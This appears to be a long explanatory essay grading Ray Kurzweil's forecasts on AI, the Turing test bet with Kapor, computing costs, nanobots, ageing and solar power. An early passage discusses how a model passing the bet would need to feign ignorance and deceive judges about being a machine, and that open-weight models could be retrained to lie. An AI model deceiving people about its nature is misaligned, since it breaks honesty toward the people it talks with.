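A machine could lose the bet without being less intelligent than the judges. If it answers hard questions in any field within seconds, the judges can tell it isn't human. Jones and Bergen found that interrogators were unusually accurate when they chose a witness as human for *not* knowing something. Bergen said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the successful models won by making the kinds of mistakes people make, and that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness".

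The persona prompt shows how much this matters. GPT-4.5 scored 73 percent overall with the prompt and 36 percent without it, though its abilities were the same. Developers can probably fix this kind of failure more easily than a lack of intelligence, but a model would have to keep feigning ignorance for two hours with each judge.

Honesty could be another obstacle, because AI companies generally train their assistants not to deceive people about being machines. One anonymous trader argued in the comments on Manifold's *AGI When?* that nobody will train an AI to lie as thoroughly as the test requires, so Kurzweil should lose under a strict reading of the rules. That seems too strong, since GPT-5 played its part well enough in an experiment, and anyone with enough computing power can retrain a model whose weights are public, such as Llama. The same trader thought Kapor might concede anyway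 if he came to believe that AIs were smart enough to pass.

### Beyond conversation

According to CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), passing for human was only ever a stand-in for matching human intelligence, and AI researchers largely abandoned it as a formal benchmark years ago. AI is now well above the ordinary human level on some of the hardest intellectual work. Within ten days in November 2026, AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, and proofs that separated major classes of algebraic problems by difficulty. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) adds that people still set the agenda, supplied the initial strategies and had to interpret the results.

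Experts had not expected this so soon. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier round of the panel that later gave the 2050 date. In that round, the median expert saw a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. The Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, was solved 14 years before that date. A single early success can't refute a 60 percent forecast, but it is a reason to suspect that the panel's other dates are also too late.

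Mathematics suits AI unusually well, though, because a computer can check a proof. Most other work cannot be checked this way, so success in mathematics is weaker evidence that AI can match people in every area.

Robots are probably further behind. When the company 1X opened orders for its household robot Neo in October 2025, it planned to have human operators guide the robot remotely through chores it had not learned. Neither the bet nor the panel's definition of AGI includes physical work, so AI could meet both standards and still be unable to clean an unfamiliar kitchen.

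Forecasters disagree partly because they define human-level AI differently. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gives a provisional 65 percent chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, Digg reported in November 2026. He means a system that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can, which is close to what Kurzweil forecast. Demis Hassabis, the company's chief executive, sets the standard at the full range of human cognitive abilities and expects AI to reach it within two to three years, The Free Press Journal reported in October.

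In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote that he had changed his mind and now expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because it advanced so fast in mathematics. In a debate that Patel published two weeks later, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. The economist John Quiggin dissented more bluntly in an October essay, *The Singularity has been postponed*.

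In February 2026, before the year's big mathematical results, forecasters on Metaculus gave AGI a 25 percent chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50 percent chance by 2033, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. In September, Kurzweil still expected human-level AI around 2029, according to itmania.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*.

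Legg and Hassabis have a commercial interest in short timelines, and the surveys may be out of date. On present evidence, it is at least as likely as not that a machine will do most desk work as well as an ordinary person by the end of 2029, but less likely that one will match people in all areas by then.

### A different route

If AI does match human intelligence by 2029, it will have done so by a route that Kurzweil only partly foresaw. He planned to copy the brain, and told O'Keefe (2013), in *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?*, that a functioning artificial brain would arrive in 2029. He described the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, as about 300 million copies of one module of roughly 100 neurons. In his account, each module learns to recognise a pattern, and the modules form a hierarchy in which simple patterns combine into complex ones.

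Brain mapping is far from that goal. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's whole brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. In 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, with some 200,000 cells and half a billion connections. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, around 600,000 times as many as the fly's. According to AI Impacts, Kurzweil claimed in 2005 that databases of brain scans and models were doubling in size about once a year. At that rate, going from a fly's brain to a human's would take 19 years, until about 2043.

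Kurzweil could fairly answer that he needed the brain's principles and not every connection, but a wiring diagram doesn't supply those principles. Biologists published the wiring of a worm with 302 neurons in 1986, and decades later they still could not fully explain the worm's behaviour from the diagram.

Developers of language models took a shortcut. They train a huge network of simple artificial units to predict the next fragment of text across a vast amount of writing, by slightly adjusting the strengths of its connections after each error. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions and solve problems. Neurons loosely inspired the units decades ago, but nobody copied the design from a brain scan.

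Kurzweil's general ideas about AI were better than his specific plan. In 2002 he rejected systems of hand-written rules in favour of pattern recognition in large, self-organising networks, which is broadly how AI advanced. He was also right that machines could learn a great deal by reading. Kapor had singled out learning from books as the flaw in Kurzweil's approach, but it turned out to be one of the best parts. In 2011 Kurzweil told VOA he was impressed that Watson, IBM's quiz-playing computer, had got its knowledge from Wikipedia and other documents without programmers building a database for it.

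Kurzweil deserves credit for this, and for publicly standing by an early date when most specialists thought a later one more likely. But a good date alone is weak evidence of a good method. Armstrong and Sotala collected dozens of dated forecasts, and some were bound to be close by luck. Kurzweil also expected hardware to be cheap enough ten years before there was a model of the whole brain, so his date depended on brain science, which has fallen behind his schedule. Cheap computing mattered more than he thought because it let developers train large networks without first understanding the brain.

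Kurzweil's later forecasts have no such shortcut, because a device that extends a person's mind has to exchange signals with living neurons, and its designers need to know what those signals mean.

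## Have the forecasts for computing, medicine, energy and merging with machines held up?

Most of the forecasts have not held up, at least on Kurzweil's schedule. Solar power has grown nearly as fast as he expected, though from a smaller base than he thought. Computing has become much cheaper, but its price-performance has improved thousands of times less than he forecast. Longevity escape velocity is already overdue by his 2009 timetable, and nanobots in the brain look very unlikely by the mid-2030s.

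### Computing

A billionfold gain in 25 years takes thirty doublings. Just over two-thirds of that time has passed since 2009, so price-performance should have doubled about twenty times by now, about a millionfold gain.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, measured the real rate for graphics processors, the chips on which most modern AI runs. Across 470 models released between 2006 and 2021, price-performance doubled every 2.46 years. For AI chips sold from 2023 to 2025, Epoch AI found a doubling time of 1.7 years. Extending the earlier rate to 2022 and the later one to the end of 2026 gives a rough total:

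| Period | Doubling time | Doublings | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mid-2009 to 2022 | 2.46 years | 5.5 | About 45-fold |
| 2023 to 2026 | 1.7 years | 2.4 | About 5-fold |
| Whole period, measured | – | 7.8 | About 230-fold |
| Whole period, forecast | 10 months | About 20 | About 1 million-fold |

The two datasets measure performance differently, so the total could easily be off by a factor of two, but that hardly matters because the forecast is too high by a factor of thousands. At the current rate, the billionfold gain would arrive in the 2060s instead of 2034.

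Kurzweil also expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second, his estimate for a human brain, by 2019. Epoch AI's average for chips sold in late 2025 works out at about 1.75 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for $1,000, counting operations on the 8-bit numbers that AI models often use. That is less than a fiftieth of his figure, and the $1,000 covers only the chip, not the rest of the computer. If performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years, $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ operations per second around 2035.

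Progress comes in spurts. Epoch AI found almost no improvement from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly a doubling per year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Kurzweil could reply that these measurements cover only one stage of a longer trend. But he expected three-dimensional molecular circuits to replace flat chips around 2020, and AI still runs on silicon.

AI advanced anyway because companies spent far more on it. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while training costs have grown 3.5-fold. Chips that improve by 49 percent a year account for nearly all of the difference. Measured in doublings, about three-quarters of the growth came from spending and the rest from cheaper computation.

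Algorithms have also improved, recently cutting the computation needed to run a model of a given ability by roughly a factor of three a year. Together with better chips, that makes a given level of AI about 4.5 times cheaper each year, faster than the 2.3-fold annual gain in Kurzweil's forecast. His forecast was about the price of computation, so it still missed, but the faster fall in the price of AI explains why the miss affected his date for human-level AI so little.

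Spending on training runs can't keep growing 3.5-fold a year for long. After ten more years at that rate, a run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $276 trillion, more than twice the world's annual output.

### Nanobots and brain implants

Kurzweil forecast that nanobots would arrive between 2034 and 2036. They would have to be as small as a blood cell, carry a computer, travel through capillaries and exchange signals with neurons. Engineers have built devices that do some of this, but none comes close to doing all of it.

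In November 2025 a team at ETH Zurich reported steering a magnetic capsule, roughly the size of a grain of sand, through blood vessels in pigs and the fluid around a sheep's brain. Magnets outside the body guide the capsule, and a magnetic field then heats it until its gel shell dissolves and releases a drug. This is among the most advanced work on medical microrobots in large animals. But the capsule has no computer and is far too big for a capillary.

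A month later, researchers at the universities of Pennsylvania and Michigan described a swimming robot that does have a computer on board. It measures 0.2 by 0.3 by 0.05 millimetres, can sense temperature, and runs on light, which would be hard to supply deep inside a body. Its volume is still about 33,000 times that of a red blood cell. If devices shrink a hundredfold in volume per decade, as Kurzweil assumes, they would take about 23 years to reach that size, until around 2048. Kurzweil seems to have made his own date a little later, writing in Fortune that medical nanorobots would help people largely overcome disease and ageing "by the end of the 2030s".

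Brain implants remain medical devices. About 200,000 people have received deep brain stimulators, which send electrical pulses into the brain to control the symptoms of Parkinson's and other diseases. More than a million have received cochlear implants, which restore some hearing by stimulating the auditory nerve. Neither device makes a healthy person more intelligent.

Newer implants read brain signals so that paralysed people can move a cursor or produce speech by trying to move or talk. Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, had about twenty trial participants in early 2026. Its implant has 1,024 electrodes, whereas Kurzweil told the Computer History Museum that nanobots would interact "with all of our neurons". The brain has about 84 million neurons for each of the implant's electrodes. Even if the number of electrodes doubled every year, reaching one per neuron would take about 26 years.

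Kurzweil could defend the forecast by using a looser definition of merging. He said in the same interview that the phone in his pocket already extended his mind, and that the brain was just a more convenient place to keep the device. If using a phone counts, over a billion people have merged with AI. But then the forecast loses most of its content, because his argument for the Singularity depends on a direct connection that lets the machine part of a person's thinking outgrow the biological part.

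### Ageing

The theorist Aubrey de Grey coined the term "longevity escape velocity" in 2004, according to The New Yorker's *How to Live Forever and Get Rich Doing It* (2025). In 2009 Kurzweil expected medicine to reach it around 2024. He reasoned that sequencing the human genome had turned medicine into an information technology, so it would double in power every year and be a million times more powerful in 20 years.

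His date for escape velocity has since moved from 2024 to about 2030 and then to about 2032, the year reported in Gefen (2026), *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’*. He put it 15 years away in 2009 and puts it six years away now, so the date has slipped by about half a year each year.

Escape velocity requires life expectancy to rise by more than a year annually, but the gains in the 2024 data were far smaller. American life expectancy at birth was 78.5 years in 2009 and 79.0 in 2024. It rose by 0.6 years in 2024, largely because fewer people died from drug overdoses and Covid-19. American life expectancy at 65 rose by only about 0.2 years. Worldwide, life expectancy at birth rose from about 70 to 73 between 2009 and 2024, or a fifth of a year annually. Much of that gain came from fewer deaths among children and younger adults rather than from slower ageing.

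Kurzweil's later wording is harder to test. In Fortune he promised escape velocity around 2030 only to "the most diligent and informed people". National averages can't refute a claim about a small group, and nobody can measure one person's remaining life expectancy directly. Evidence for the claim would come decades later, if diligent people stopped dying at the usual ages.

Kurzweil offers his own health as evidence of progress. A recent drug has brought his LDL cholesterol down to 10, and an external device monitors his glucose and acts as an artificial pancreas. He was also right about RNA interference, one of the tools he described in 2009. It switches genes off and has produced approved medicines since 2018. But all of these treat particular diseases, and preventing heart disease does not stop aging.

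Cheaper biological data has not sped up medicine as much as Kurzweil expected. Sequencing a human genome cost about $100,000 in 2009 and costs a few hundred dollars now, but clinical trials still take years. Kurzweil now argues that AI will search millions of possible drugs and simulate their effects. This would shorten the search for treatments, but as Kelly objected, it can't replace long trials unless the simulations become good enough for doctors and regulators to trust.

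Gefen writes that scientists are "intrigued, but far from convinced". Most of the research he describes is still in cells, animals or early human trials, and much of it targets specific diseases of old age. In a 2024 paper in *Nature Aging*, S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues found that gains in life expectancy had slowed since 1990 in the longest-lived countries. They considered radical life extension implausible this century unless someone finds a way to slow ageing. Kurzweil expects someone to do that, so the past trend doesn't prove him wrong. But new drugs typically take about a decade to develop, which makes 2032 very unlikely even if a good candidate already exists.

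### Solar power and self-driving cars

Kurzweil told the Computer History Museum that solar output had doubled every two years for 20 years and was eight doublings away from meeting all the world's energy needs. At that rate, it would meet them in 2025. On the 2011 tour he still said eight doublings, which implies 2027.

Kurzweil was nearly right about how fast solar power would grow. The world generated about 20 terawatt-hours of solar electricity in 2009 and about 2,100 in 2024, doubling roughly every 2.2 years. The International Energy Agency expected much slower growth at the time.

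The forecast's starting point was too high. Eight doublings multiply output by 256, so solar would have needed to supply about 0.4 percent of the world's energy in 2009 to reach 100 percent. It supplied only about 0.1 percent of electricity and less of total energy, which also includes fuel for vehicles, heating and industry. Solar reached 7 percent of the world's electricity in 2024 and almost 9 percent in the first half of 2025. Its share of all energy is between 1 and 3 percent, depending on how analysts count the heat wasted when power stations burn fuel.

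Solar is still five or six doublings short of meeting all energy needs, and output has lately taken closer to three years to double, so it will not meet them by 2027, or by 2029, the date implied in the film. Even if that pace continued, which is doubtful as solar's share grows, it would take until the early 2040s. Kurzweil's forecast about cost was more accurate. He expected solar to undercut fossil fuels by about 2014, and by around 2020 it was the cheapest source of new electricity in much of the world.

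On the tour, Kurzweil conceded that he had been wrong about self-driving cars. In 1999 he had expected them on intelligent highways by 2009. By the end of 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis were giving several hundred thousand paid rides a week in a few American cities, using sensors and software in the car instead of in the road. The cars came more than a decade late and are still unavailable to most people.

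### How large is the Singularity supposed to be?

The Singularity isn't due until 2045, but Kurzweil now seems to expect less of it. In 2011 he told WNYC Studios that the gain would be billionfold. He later said "many millions fold" on the Lex Fridman Podcast, and the figure in recent reports of his views is a millionfold.

A thousandfold difference is only ten doublings, about a decade's growth at the rate Kurzweil usually quotes. The change may not be a retreat, because the 2011 figure covers civilization as a whole, including machines that are not part of anyone's mind, while on the podcast he spoke of "our intelligence", which could mean the intelligence of people who have merged with machines. His argument has never depended on the exact number, and nobody could check it in 2045 because he has not said how to measure intelligence on this scale.

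Computing hardware is far behind Kurzweil's forecast. In 2005 he calculated that $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ calculations per second by the mid-2040s. If the price-performance of chips keeps doubling every 1.7 years, it will buy about 5 × 10¹⁷. A trillion dollars would then buy about five times the capacity he assigns to all human brains combined, rather than the billion times he expected. Hardware in 2045 would be roughly where he forecast it would be in the early 2030s. That could still transform society, particularly if algorithms keep improving, but it would fall short of the threshold he chose for the Singularity.

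### Who marks the predictions?

Kurzweil's admirers often cite a success rate of 86 percent. The figure comes from *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010), in which he graded 147 of his predictions for 2009, most of them from *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He judged 115 entirely correct and 12 "essentially correct", meaning he expected them to come true within a few years. The 86 percent counts both groups, or 127 predictions. He called another 17 partially correct and only three wrong.

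Earlier that year Kurzweil had claimed a score of 102 out of 108, or 94 percent. Rennie examined that score in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* and argued that Kurzweil's clearest successes were often unoriginal. Kurzweil gets credit for predicting in 1990 that people would use computer networks for everyday tasks, but the French already did. Their government began giving out Minitel terminals in 1981, and by 1987 almost three million were in use for finding phone numbers and chatting with strangers.

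Rennie also objected that Kurzweil stretched the meaning of ordinary words. Kurzweil had predicted that three-dimensional chips would be common in 2009 and insisted that they were, although they were still a niche product. He defended a prediction about displays in eyeglasses by saying that some existed and that he had never said they would be common. Rennie found it hard to reconcile these defences with Kurzweil's complaint that critics read him too literally.

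Stuart Armstrong, who had also studied forecasts of human-level AI with Sotala, recruited other people to grade Kurzweil's predictions. For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), volunteers rated 172 statements about 2009 from the 1999 book on a five-point scale from true to false, with "cannot decide" in the middle. *Assessing Kurzweil* reports that 18 people offered to help through the forum Less Wrong and a Reddit group about the future, and nine took part. Each graded the statements in a different random order, so that those who stopped early wouldn't all have graded the same ones. A second group came from Youtopia, a site for volunteers. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 34 people and 105 statements about 2019.

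| Year predicted | Graders | True or weakly true | Cannot decide | False or weakly false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2009 | Armstrong's nine volunteers | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| 2009 | Youtopia volunteers | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| 2019 | 34 volunteers | 24% | 10% | 65% |

Much of the gap between 86 and 42 percent probably comes from how people read the predictions. For example, Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 people who spoke different languages would commonly use translation software to talk by phone. He defended the claim by pointing to smartphone apps that appeared at the end of 2009, though he allowed that people could quibble about "common". On Armstrong's scale, a volunteer who took "commonly used" to mean "available" could mark the claim true, while one who agreed on the facts but took it to mean that many callers used such software would have to mark it false or weakly false.

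The score also depends on how graders divide the text. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong counted this as two predictions, and one volunteer marked the first false and the second true, for a score of one out of two. As a single prediction, it would have failed. Splitting can also lower Kurzweil's score when several statements depend on the same mistaken assumption. Every volunteer marked the same five predictions for 2019 false, and all five concerned virtual reality or lifelike remote communication.

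The volunteers' scores are more credible than Kurzweil's, because the volunteers had less at stake and he consistently gave himself the benefit of the doubt. But 42 percent isn't a bad result for specific predictions made ten years ahead. Armstrong thought even 30 percent was much better than chance, since most detailed claims about the future turn out false. He called Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster with "very poor self-assessment". A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* noticed that the errors were concentrated in hardware and biology, while the predictions about software did much better. Live captions and translation apps for ordinary conversation, which Kurzweil had predicted for 2019, arrived in the few years before that date.
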